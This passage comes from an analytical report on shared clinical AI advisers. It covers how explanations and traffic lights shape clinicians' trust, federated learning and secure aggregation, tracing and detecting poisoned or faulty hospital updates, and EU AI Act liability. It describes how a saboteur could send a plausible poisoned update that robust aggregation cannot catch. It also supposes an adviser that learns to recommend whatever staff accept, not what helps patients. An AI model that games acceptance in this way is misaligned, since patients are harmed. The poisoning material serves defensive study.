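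The errors were probably easier for the traffic light to detect than they would be in a hospital. The researchers planted them in the recommendations, and another model has a fair chance of detecting a planted error. A model's natural mistakes are harder for other models to detect, because different models tend to make the same ones. If the sepsis adviser misjudges dialysis patients because their low blood pressure usually has another cause, three checking models trained on data from similar hospitals may make the same mistake and show a green light.

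A traffic light is also a form of advice. Physicians who reject a recommendation because the light is red have avoided an error, but they may not have judged the case any more independently. A future trial could test this by showing a green light for some wrong recommendations. If physicians with the nudges then did worse than physicians without them, they would be deferring to the light instead of the adviser.

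### When explanations help

Explanations are supposed to let users judge the advice for themselves. In a 2026 experiment, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Some had no help. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

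Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a plain diagnosis. The list had no clear benefit. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors to notice when the AI is wrong. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this:

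| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were right | Followed when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five (first choice) | 65% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning was much safer than a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it. But radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain diagnosis. These rates come from only a handful of cases in each format. Part of the improvement came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also made it more accurate. Step-by-step reasoning stayed ahead after the researchers adjusted for this, but the effect was no longer significant when they kept only the cases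 where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

Romeo and Conti, however, conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve their decisions, and can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. In one study they describe, heatmaps on mammograms improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that visual explanations also failed to remove the harm in Jabbour's experiment with biased models.

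Citations also make users more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians dermatology questions, first without help and then with an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 35% of the time (8 of 23 cases) if at least one source seemed to support the AI, and 92% of the time if none did.

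The physicians had some reason to trust the sources, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians found a supporting source, and on 66% of the others. But the comparison wasn't randomised, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it.

These results are easier to reconcile if many explanations simply make advice more persuasive, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a nurse is right about 80% of patients and an adviser is right about 90%, with unrelated errors, and an explanation makes the nurse 20 percentage points more likely to switch to the adviser's answer whenever they disagree. Out of 1,000 patients, only the adviser is right about 180, so the explanation leads to 36 more correct decisions. Only the nurse is right about 80, so it also leads to 16 more errors, leaving a net gain of 20 correct decisions.

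Now suppose the patients are on dialysis at hospital C, where the adviser is right only 60% of the time. The same explanation leads to 24 more correct decisions and 64 more errors, a net loss of 40. In general, the change is

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{extra persuasion} \times (\text{adviser's accuracy} - \text{user's accuracy})$$

so an explanation that only persuades will help when the adviser is better than the user and do harm when it is worse. This fits much of the evidence. Studies with a fairly accurate AI tend to find benefits, and studies that deliberately include many errors tend to find harm. A shared adviser will often be in both situations at once, at different hospitals or with different patients.

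To do better than this, an explanation has to persuade people more when the advice is right than when it is wrong, which requires including something the user can check against what they know. "High risk, mainly because of low blood pressure; the model has no information about dialysis" would give a nurse at C a reason to look for a catheter. A paragraph on why low blood pressure is a sign of sepsis would be accurate but would probably make the nurse more likely to start fluids. Romeo and Conti also favour explanations that prompt people to verify the advice, and cite a hiring study in which people who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions.

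### Combining separate judgements

A hospital could stop showing people the AI's advice instead of helping them weigh it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI each judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues tested this method on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. It was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. They worked out what would have happened by recombining judgements people had already made, and no hospital used the method in the study.

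If the two people are equally accurate and everyone's errors are independent, the accuracy of this method is

$$p_H\,p_A + p_H^2(1-p_A) + p_H(1-p_H)\,p_A$$

where $p_H$ is each person's accuracy and $p_A$ is the AI's. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with whoever it is. With nurses who are right 80% of the time and an adviser that is right 90% of the time, the result is 92.8%. For dialysis patients at C, where the adviser is right 60% of the time, it is 83.2%, still better than one nurse alone.

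The second figure is optimistic, because people and AI tend to find the same cases hard. In these datasets, when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who received the same wrong advice after making their own judgement rejected it 80% of the time. The method still did better overall because the AI was usually right, and tie-breakers sided with its correct answers about twice as often as people who received them as advice. If tie-breakers at C rejected only 47% of the adviser's errors, accuracy for dialysis patients would fall to about 73%, which is lower than a single nurse's accuracy.

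Another objection, one of principle, is that the nurse's judgement is now completely independent but the nurse no longer decides. If Adam Hart had worked under this rule, his refusal to give fluids would have counted as one vote and the alert as another. A tie-breaker who saw the case as the charge nurse did would have decided in favour of fluids, and Hart's look at the catheter would have counted no more than an opinion formed at a workstation. Whoever wrote the rule would already have decided how much weight to give the bedside nurse.

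Berger and colleagues reply in effect that a person still approves every final choice, which is true. Staff can also read, criticise and change a written rule, whereas nobody can inspect a tired nurse's habit of clicking "accept". The rule could require the tie-breaker to examine the patient, or let the first nurse call a doctor when the vote goes the other way. These changes would restore some control to the person at the bedside, but they would add work. The method is already labour-intensive, since it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The nurse and adviser in the example disagree about 26% of patients, which would be a serious burden for hospital C, with two nurses on at night.

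For shared learning, the method has the attraction that every human judgement it collects is untouched by the advice.

### Choosing what the adviser aims at

The approaches so far let users decide how to respond to the advice, but not what the adviser is trying to achieve. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) tested a film recommender that gave users some control over its aim. For 53 days, 22 people in six countries got recommendations from a catalogue of 8,807 titles. A shared model learned from their viewing histories by federated learning. Users could choose between recommendations based on their tastes and a more varied mix of genres. They could also switch to a local-only mode, which kept their device out of the shared learning.

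The participants changed their settings 248 times, an average of about 11 each, and rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5. They clicked on 65.37% of the recommendations in the personalised mode and 62.07% in the varied one. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalisation, but the evidence for this is thin. Even if the 1,867 recommendations were evenly split between the modes and every click were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 8 percentage points. With only 22 people, a few enthusiasts could account for the difference.

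The study is more convincing as a demonstration that a live federated system can give people these choices. In a hospital, the equivalent of choosing a mode would be choosing how many false alarms to accept for each extra case of sepsis detected. Local-only mode is like declining an update, except that the user also stops contributing to everyone else's model.

What is best for one user sometimes seems to conflict with what is best for users as a group. *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?* (Dove, Balestra and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an app that directs drivers to an airport. The app can show a long detour that avoids traffic and gives drivers who follow it a 90% chance of catching their flight, but only 15% will follow it because it looks wrong. It can instead show a direct route that 90% will follow, which gives those drivers a 15% chance. Drivers who ignore the app have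 a 1% chance.

Dove and colleagues asked people which kind of advice an app should give in this and three other situations. Of the 817 people whose answers they kept, 81% preferred the advice that works best for those who follow it. The share was 90% for the airport and about 75% for advice on healthier living. Preferences were similar whether people answered as a developer, answered as a user, or judged which advice was more ethical.

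In the airport example, however, the two options help almost equally many people. Out of 100 drivers shown the detour, 15 follow it and on average 13.5 of them catch their flights, as does about one of the 85 who don't follow it. Out of 100 shown the direct route, 90 follow it and on average 13.5 catch their flights. The options differ in who benefits. A driver who would follow any advice has a 90% chance of catching the flight if shown the detour and a 15% chance if shown the direct route. So people who chose the detour were not helping a few drivers at the expense of many, and we can't learn from the experiment whether they would.

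If the direct route gave a 30% chance instead, about 27 of the 100 drivers would catch their flights, nearly twice as many as with the detour. There would then be a real dilemma, but the app could avoid much of it by showing both routes with their chances of success and letting each driver choose.

An adviser that learns from whether people accept its advice may never offer that choice. The app would record that 90% of drivers accept the direct route and 15% the detour. If it treated acceptance as success, it would learn to recommend the direct route to everyone. Similarly, a sepsis adviser could learn to suggest whatever nurses find easiest to accept. To prevent this, the hospitals have to make patients' health the adviser's goal and measure it separately from whether staff followed the advice.

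### When there is little time

Most of these experiments gave people plenty of time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of a time limit on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Each time, half the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they gave up an accurate estimate for a wrong one from the AI. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, so when they went wrong their estimates were further from the truth.

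If a nurse has only ninety seconds to decide, it probably matters how much of that time comes before the advice. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to look at the case before seeing the advice. A short deadline afterwards made the advice more influential, though the effects depended on the task. This favours delaying the advice a little, with a way to skip the delay in an emergency. But nurses will skip it most on the busiest shifts, so the labels least influenced by the advice will come mainly from quiet shifts.

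A traffic light takes a second to read, so it is the easiest of these aids to use in a hurry and also the easiest to obey without thinking. The trial of nudges did not test this. Step-by-step reasoning takes much longer to read. GPT-4's explanations in the radiology experiment averaged 189 words, which take about 47 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, over half of the nurse's time. One line giving the main reason for the alert and the most important information the model lacks would be more realistic.

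When the first nurse and the adviser judge a case separately, the nurse doesn't have to weigh any advice, but a disagreement has to wait for a second person. If nobody is free, the hospital needs a default, such as treating whenever the adviser recommends it. On a busy night, that default would decide most disputed cases.

Choices about the adviser's aims are affected least, because people can make them in advance. Staff at hospital C can decide in the afternoon how many false alarms two nurses can check overnight and set the alert threshold to match.

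## Tracing a bad recommendation back to its source

Hospital C can choose its own alert threshold, but some of its alerts will still be wrong. Suppose the shared sepsis adviser flags a dialysis patient at C who has low blood pressure but no infection. A nurse with ninety seconds to decide starts fluids, which the patient's kidneys can't clear, and the patient ends up on a ventilator. C wants to know where the bad advice came from, and hospitals A and B want to know whether the same thing could happen to their patients.

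### The double black box

Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, argue that such questions may be very hard to answer. Written out, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Users cannot see why the model gave the answer it did.
2. Nobody can inspect all the data that the model learned from.
3. So nobody can trace an error to the site that caused it.
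4. So nobody can hold that site to account.

They call the inability to see the model's reasons "inference opacity" and the inability to inspect its data "federation opacity", which together make a double black box. In their example, a site contributes poor data, the model learns a false association, and doctors give several patients the wrong treatment. Unless someone can identify the site, nobody can hold it accountable for the harm or deter others from similar carelessness. The developers may have to withdraw the model from every hospital and redesign it.

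Users can't see why a large neural network answers as it does, but they can read the weights of a logistic regression. If the model gives low blood pressure a weight of 0.62, that would explain why it raised an alert, but not why it learned that weight. Some tools link a model's output to the training examples that influenced it most, but Hatherley and colleagues point out that these tools need access to the examples, which federated learning prevents.

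The claim that nobody can inspect all the data needs qualifying. Hatherley and colleagues grant that each hospital can inspect its own records, so together the three hospitals can check all 10,000. One could also reply that developers often neglect central datasets. Hatherley and colleagues note that developers have often outsourced preparing such data to low-paid online workers. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, found 49 pairs of identical images in a public benchmark of skin photographs. In 17 of these pairs, one copy was in the training data and the other in the test data, so a model could have been tested on an image it was trained on.

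But Malkani could find the duplicates because the images were available to search. If a patient comes to harm, someone can go back and check a central dataset, even if nobody had examined it properly before. Self-audits also miss errors that show up only when hospitals compare their records. Suppose hospital A dates the onset of sepsis from a blood test and hospital B from the first dose of antibiotics. Each hospital is consistent and would pass its own audit, but the model learns from a mixture of two definitions.

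Hospitals can reduce this problem by sharing counts instead of records. If each hospital reported how many of its patients with low blood pressure had sepsis, C's 7 out of 200 would probably stand out, and the developers could ask why. So a federation's opacity depends partly on what its members agree to report.

Errors may still be traceable. In ordinary federated averaging, the coordinator receives each hospital's weights, so it can see 0.8 from A, 0.6 from B and −0.4 from C without seeing any records. Hatherley and colleagues say that tracing is "incredibly difficult", which is more cautious than the numbered version of their argument. Tracing becomes much harder when the coordinator can't see the individual updates either.

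Tracing may also fail to find anyone to blame. The weight that harmed the patient at C came mostly from A, but A's records were accurate and the advice suits A's own patients. The mistake was to use one weight for everyone, or to install the model at C without testing it on dialysis patients. A federation can still hold a hospital to account without tracing an injury to it. For instance, it could require each hospital to have two clinicians check a sample of labels every year, and suspend any hospital that didn't.

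### What secure aggregation hides from an investigator

With secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the combined update of 0.62. The hospitals might have sent 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4, or all sent 0.62. Hiding the individual updates protects patients, but an investigator needs them to find out which hospital sent what.

In a federation of three hospitals, it is hard to reveal partial information without exposing each hospital's weight. Suppose the coordinator can obtain one weighted sum for all three (0.62) and another for A and B (0.66). Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.04, and dividing by C's 10% share gives C's weight of −0.4. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler et al., 2021) shows that this can happen unintentionally when different users take part in different rounds. If their updates change little between rounds, the server can work out every user's update in about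 as many rounds as there are users. The paper proposes restricting which users can take part together, which prevents this but slows training.

Good records help an investigator without exposing the sites' model updates. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) describes a system that links each training run to the sites that approved it, the software versions they used and the resulting model. An investigator could use these records to find that one hospital had run outdated software, but not that its labels were wrong. *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2026) proposes that sites keep their data and logs and share signed summaries of them. The signature proves who made a summary, but the summary may still be false.

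The three hospitals could also agree to keep their updates and give the coordinator a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. After a serious incident, all three would hand the stored updates to an investigator, who could check them against the fingerprints and confirm that they added up to the recorded total. The investigator might be able to infer something about patients from the updates, but the coordinator would not, and each hospital's updates would stay private unless such an incident occurred.

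### FedAttr: comparing groups with and without a client

In *FedAttr*, Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026) try to identify a client's contribution while keeping secure aggregation. They designed their method for a copyright dispute rather than for medical errors. A publisher wants to know which members of a federation trained a language model on its documents in breach of a licence. The publisher has planted a watermark in the documents, such as a set of invented facts, which a model trained on them will pick up.

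In the main experiment there were ten clients, and three had used the watermarked documents. For each client, in each round:

1. The server obtains the total update for five random groups of six that include the client, and for five random groups of five that do not.
2. It averages each set of totals and subtracts one average from the other. The other clients' updates cancel out on average, which leaves a noisy estimate of this client's update.
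3. The publisher adds the estimate to the current model and measures how much stronger the watermark becomes.

The publisher then combines each client's scores over five rounds and flags any client whose combined score is above a threshold. The publisher must measure the change in the watermark because the shared model has already absorbed some of it from earlier rounds. When Zhang and colleagues tested the clients' updates directly, without measuring this change, they flagged between 57% and 71% of the innocent clients.

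FedAttr found all the guilty clients and flagged no innocent ones when the clients' data were similar, and it added 6.3% to the training time. When the data differed sharply, it found only 67% of the guilty clients. In the most extreme test it also flagged 11% of the innocent ones. Hospitals' data often differ a lot, and a false accusation could drive a hospital out of the federation.

A hospital that miscodes sepsis leaves no watermark to test for. An investigator could perhaps measure the bad advice instead, for example by checking the risk the model gives to dialysis patients with low blood pressure. Zhang and colleagues did not test this approach. In C's case, it would point to A, even though A did nothing wrong.

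The privacy protection is also weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a single estimate reveals about a client's update, assuming that all clients' data come from the same distribution. The limit covers what the publisher receives, but the server sees all the totals. In the main experiment, the server collects 100 totals per round for only ten unknown updates. With that many different groups, it could almost certainly solve for every update exactly. It wouldn't need the assumption So and colleagues made, that updates change little between rounds, because all the totals come from the same round. Clients therefore have to trust the server not to do the calculation. With three hospitals, the method offers no privacy, because each group that excludes the target would have to contain a single hospital.

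### VeilFL: naming a client after repeated faults

*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) considers a federation whose members take part anonymously. If its servers reject five updates, they can't tell whether five members made one mistake each or one member made five.

In VeilFL, each member splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each of two servers. Neither server can read the update, but together they can check that its overall size is within a limit. The member also attaches a pseudonym that changes every round. Only sending an oversized update and submitting more than once in a round count as faults.

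After a fault, a committee reveals a permanent tag that links the fault to the same member's other faults without naming the member. Once the member has a set number of linked faults, a second committee can authorise the registrar to look up the member's identity. Mishra and colleagues require repeated faults before this step because an oversized update may be an accident.

VeilFL reveals much less than FedAttr. Nobody learns a member's update, and members with no faults stay anonymous. But this depends on more parties behaving well. The two servers must follow the protocol and not collude, the registrar and the public log of faults must be honest, and neither committee can have enough corrupt members to open a record on their own. In the prototype, preparing a submission took about 2 milliseconds, checking one took about 3, and each stage of identification took less than 4.3. These times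 exclude training, the network and the size check, so they show only that the added cryptography adds little computing time.

Mishra and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful updates that stay within the size limit, which would include most errors a hospital worries about. Suppose each hospital's weight had to be between −1 and 1. C's −0.4 would pass, whether it came from dialysis patients, miscoding or malice, so a hospital that miscoded sepsis could contribute for years without committing a fault. The limit would stop C from pulling the shared weight below 0.56, but A, with 60% of the records, could still pull it down to −0.46.

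### How one contribution can harm everyone

Hatherley and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker either corrupts the records a site trains on or tampers with the update it sends. Careless sites can do similar damage by accident, for example with a miscalibrated scanner or reversed labels. Federated averaging has no defence against either, because a site can move the average as far as it likes by sending a large enough number.

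Outlier-resistant aggregation replaces the average with a rule that extreme values affect less. The simplest is the median, the middle value when the updates are put in order. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which with three hospitals leaves only the median. Suppose a saboteur at C or A sends a weight of −40:

| Rule | All honest | C sends −40 | A sends −40 |
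|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by records | 0.62 | −3.34 | −23.86 |
| Median, counting each hospital once | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Median weighted by records | 0.8 | 0.8 | −40 |

A median that counts each hospital once completely resists a saboteur at C. But it gives C's honest −0.4 no more influence than the saboteur's −40, so the dialysis patient gets almost the same bad advice as before. Weighting the median by records is worse, because A has more than half the records and so its value always becomes the shared weight.

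Malkani found both problems in real medical data, testing eight aggregation rules on three datasets divided by hospital or region, in 54,214 training runs. In the heart disease dataset, which came from four hospitals, the rules that ignored size discounted the Swiss hospital, which had only 6% of the training data. But in the other two datasets, they tended to discount larger sites. Under these rules, a site loses influence because its updates are unusual, whatever its size.

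In the skin-image data, one centre held 53.4% of the training images, so it determined the weighted median. When this centre turned hostile, the attack lowered accuracy by 16 to 25 percentage points under rules that depended on size, but by only 2 to 4 points under rules that counted sites equally. The latter rules lost another 7.5 to 10.4 points because the centre's honest data were missing. Small federations also have fewer rules to choose from. To withstand one bad participant, the Krum rule, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five participants, and the stricter Bulyan rule needs at least seven.

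### Telling a saboteur from an unusual hospital

A saboteur who wanted the adviser to miss sepsis could send exactly −0.4, and no rule could distinguish that number from the one C sent honestly. Several methods therefore use additional evidence. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) compares how the sites' models organise their inputs, but an unusual result could come from different patients, a drifting sensor or corrupted data. In *FedGuard* (2025), the server keeps a small set of clean data to help recognise malicious updates. For the sepsis adviser, that set would have to include dialysis patients, or C's update might still look malicious.

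The best evidence would come from patients. An outside auditor could confirm which of C's new patients had sepsis and compare how well C's own model and the shared one identify them. C's model should do better if C is honest and its data are representative, and worse if C is a saboteur. The hospitals could also check dialysis patients at A and B. If low blood pressure is a poor sign of sepsis in those patients too, C was right, and the model needs dialysis as an input.

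This could take a long time at C, which sees only about four sepsis patients a month. Meanwhile, the federation could leave C's update out of the shared model and let C keep a final layer trained on its own patients. That would protect A and B if C is a saboteur, without forcing an honest C to follow advice that harms its patients.

### Measuring a contribution by leaving it out

Another way to investigate a bad recommendation is to ask what the model would have done without a particular hospital. The leave-one-out score for hospital *i* is

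$$\text{LOO}(i) = v(M) - v(M - U_i)$$

where *M* is the shared model, $U_i$ is the hospital's update and *v* is the model's performance on a test set.

The same comparison works for a single weight. If the coordinator averages the remaining hospitals' weights in proportion to their records, the weight for low blood pressure is 0.73 without C, 0.63 without B and 0.35 without A. Hospital A therefore contributed most to the false alert. This measures only influence, so the investigator still has to find out whether A did anything wrong.

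The score also depends on whose patients are in the test set. C's update may make the model worse for the average patient but better for C's own patients, so C could score badly on one test set and well on another. In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) assume a test set that represents the whole population, which would put C at a disadvantage.

Leaving out one hospital at a time can also miss shared errors. If hospitals A and B both mislabel the same kind of patient, removing either one leaves the error in place, so neither is identified as a source. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) recommends the Shapley value for such interactions, which averages the effect of adding a hospital to every possible group of the others. An exact calculation needs a model for every group, which is easy for three hospitals but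 takes over a million models for twenty.

With secure aggregation, only C knows its own update, so only C can calculate its leave-one-out score, and it has an incentive to exaggerate. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose a score that relies on the other hospitals' calculations instead. Each of them measures how much everyone else's updates improve the starting model, once with its own update already included and once without it. Those updates always include C's, so combining the results gives an indirect estimate of C's contribution. In tests on medical and everyday images, the new scores came closer to the Shapley ranking than leave-one-out did. But the method assumes that hospitals train honestly and do not collude, so it is better suited to dividing rewards than to detecting sabotage.

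Hospitals may dispute their scores even when the scores only determine rewards. *FedRandom* (2026) notes that scores vary with the aggregation rule, and that the lowest-scoring participant would probably object to the choice of method. A hospital would have a stronger reason to object if the scores were used to accuse it of injuring a patient.

### Removing a hospital's influence

If the investigation finds that B has been miscoding sepsis, the most reliable way to remove B's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without B. This also discards whatever was good in B's data. In Malkani's experiments, under the rules that counted sites equally, training without the largest site reduced accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 points on skin images and by 15.0 to 19.1 points on heart disease. If B can correct its records, retraining with the corrected ones would usually be better.

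Subtracting B's stored updates would take less computation than retraining, but it works properly only for a single round. From the second round on, A and C start training from a model that B has already influenced, so their updates carry some of B's error too. After 200 rounds, as in the EXAM project, there is no simple way to separate B's error from the other updates. "Machine unlearning" methods try to remove data's influence without full retraining. The most direct way to check them is to compare the result with a model retrained without the data, which requires the computation they are meant to avoid.

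Retraining without B may not be enough if the hospitals have been using the adviser, because advice influenced by B's errors has already affected outcomes in A's and C's records. The hospitals would have to use records from before the faulty version or from a holdout set, and retrain any final layers built on the old model.

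## Who answers for a recommendation in law and in practice

Retraining the adviser protects future patients, but a patient it has already harmed may want an explanation, an apology or money. People are responsible for a harm if it was partly their doing and they should have acted differently. They are accountable if they have to explain themselves to someone who can question them and impose consequences. They are liable if the law makes them pay or accept a penalty.

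A person or organisation can be responsible, accountable or liable without being the other two. A hospital is usually liable for a nurse's careless mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong. A developer who ignored a warning may be responsible for an injury but accountable to nobody if no court or regulator ever asks about it.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for them. He still wanted to judge each official by what that person contributed, knew and was free to do, rather than blame only the person at the top or only the organisation as a whole.

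The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame often falls on one person even when many share responsibility. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a system they hardly controlled, which protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When twenty hospitals and a software company have shaped a recommendation, the doctor who accepted it may be the only person whose name appears next to it in the patient's record.

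*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) illustrates how a hospital can create a moral crumple zone without meaning to. The hospital installs a fast and accurate adviser, perhaps for sepsis, and asks its doctors only to check the output. Because checking is quick, it gives each doctor more patients. The doctors then have so little time that most simply accept the advice, but they are still the official overseers when it is wrong. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that such doctors become a "liability sponge", a term they borrow from Elish and Tim Hwang.

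### One missed infection and five parties

Suppose that at hospitals A, B and C, 20% of patients over 75 who arrive confused but without a fever have sepsis. Hospital A changes its record software and, by mistake, starts to label half of these cases as free of sepsis. The three hospitals train their shared adviser on the following records:

| Hospital | Patients of this kind | Had sepsis | Labelled as sepsis |
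|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| All three | 500 | 100 | 70 |

The adviser learns to estimate the risk of sepsis at 14% instead of 20%. Hospital C has set it to recommend treatment above 15%. A doctor at C sees a confused woman of 80 without a fever, accepts the advice that she needs no treatment for sepsis, and sends her to an ordinary ward, where she goes into septic shock.

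The adviser would have recommended treatment if the labels had been correct, or if C had set the threshold at 12%. The doctor might also have found the infection by ordering more tests. A, C and the doctor can each truthfully say that the harm would not have happened if one of the others had acted differently.

We can ask a doctor to examine the patient, use information the adviser lacks and have a reason for agreeing with it, but not to detect a labelling error at another hospital. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what the doctor did, and whether that practice has a logical basis. Holm and colleagues argue that if an adviser usually outperforms its users, a patient will struggle to prove that following it was negligent unless the error was obvious. Accurate advisers could therefore cause fewer injuries but leave each injured patient with less chance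 of compensation. A widely shared adviser could make this worse, because if doctors at most hospitals accept the same wrong advice, accepting it may begin to look like responsible practice.

Hospital C chose the threshold, the staffing and the software version. In England, a hospital may be liable as the doctor's employer, or directly for failing to provide a safe system of care. C should have tested the adviser on its own patients, but the test would probably not have revealed this error. The adviser predicts seven cases among C's 50 patients (14%), and C recorded ten. Even if 14% were the true rate, C would see ten or more cases about 15% of the time.

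Hospital A should check its labels, especially after changing its software, and warn the others as soon as it finds a mistake. It is less clear what A legally owes a patient at Hospital C whom it never treated. However, A joined the federation knowing that its records would affect other hospitals' patients, so it can hardly argue that harm to them was unforeseeable.

The coordinator was in the best position to notice the problem. If the hospitals had reported their counts, the coordinator would have seen sepsis in 10% of these patients at A and 20% at B and C. With this many patients, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 500 times. It might still have been a real difference between the hospitals' patients, so the coordinator would have had to ask A about it.

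We can ask the developer to test the adviser separately on older patients and tell the hospitals about its weaknesses. But if most of the test records also came from A, they would contain the same error and the results would look better than they should. The developer should therefore have an independent clinician check some of the labels.

On these facts, A and the coordinator bear most of the responsibility. C shares that responsibility if it left the doctor too little time to examine the patient. The doctor was closest to the patient, but had the least chance of discovering why the advice was wrong.

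### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets safety rules and fines for breaking them, but it does not say who must compensate an injured patient. Giorgetti and colleagues point out that the Act can still affect liability indirectly, because someone with a duty to oversee a system is easier to blame when the system fails. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use it in their work. In the example, the developer is probably the provider and C is a deployer.

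Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the drafting history doesn't explain why. They also argue that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides duties between providers and deployers. For example, the provider designs the screen, but the hospital, as deployer, decides how many patients each nurse has. Awareness of the bias may not help much, since physicians trained to evaluate AI critically still did worse when its advice contained errors.

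Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This overlaps with two of the conditions for staying in control, independent judgement and being able to refuse a recommendation without excessive difficulty. But the article leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum time for a decision, so a hospital that gives nurses ninety seconds to decide might still argue that it supports them.

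A hospital that has reason to think a system is dangerous must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, the hospital must tell the provider immediately. It has no duty under this article to tell other hospitals with the same adviser, so A and B would have to rely on the provider or the authorities to warn them.

Article 26 also requires deployers to check the data they enter to get advice, as far as they control it, but this duty doesn't cover the labels that A contributes to training. Article 10 makes the provider responsible for the quality of training data, but in a federation the provider cannot inspect that data.

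Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to address any resulting feedback loops. This would cover an adviser that learned from nurses' acceptance of its own mistakes. It fits the septic shock example less well, because the first version's estimate was correct. A developer could also argue that a model which stays fixed until a new version replaces it does not "continue to learn", even though replacing it every year can create the same loop. A regulator who cares about patients should reject both arguments, but the wording permits them.

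### When the rules start to apply

These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. The first group includes hiring and credit assessment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that medical devices belong to the second, so the date for the sepsis adviser is 2 August 2028. (Emergency triage is on the list of sensitive uses, so an adviser that also decides which patients doctors see first may have to comply sooner.)

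Systems on the market before these dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly. The July regulation does not settle whether retraining on new records counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a developer could release an adviser in July 2028 and keep retraining it for years without following these rules. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

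The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. A separate European Commission (2025) proposal on devices would amend the list of product laws in the AI Act. The July regulation moved machinery to a part of that list where most of the Act does not apply directly. If medical devices moved there too, Articles 14, 15 and 26 would no longer apply to them directly.

Adapting the shared model could also change hospital C's legal role. Under Article 25, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* reproduces, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Training its own final layer might count as a substantial modification by C. The Act's definition excludes changes that the provider planned in the original assessment, so the developer could protect C by including local layers in that assessment, much as a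 change control plan does in the United States.

The July regulation makes it easier to check for bias by letting deployers process sensitive data, such as health records, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct it. They may not pass the data to anyone else for this purpose, so C could investigate whether the adviser works poorly for its older patients but could not send their records to A for comparison.

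### Product liability for software that keeps learning
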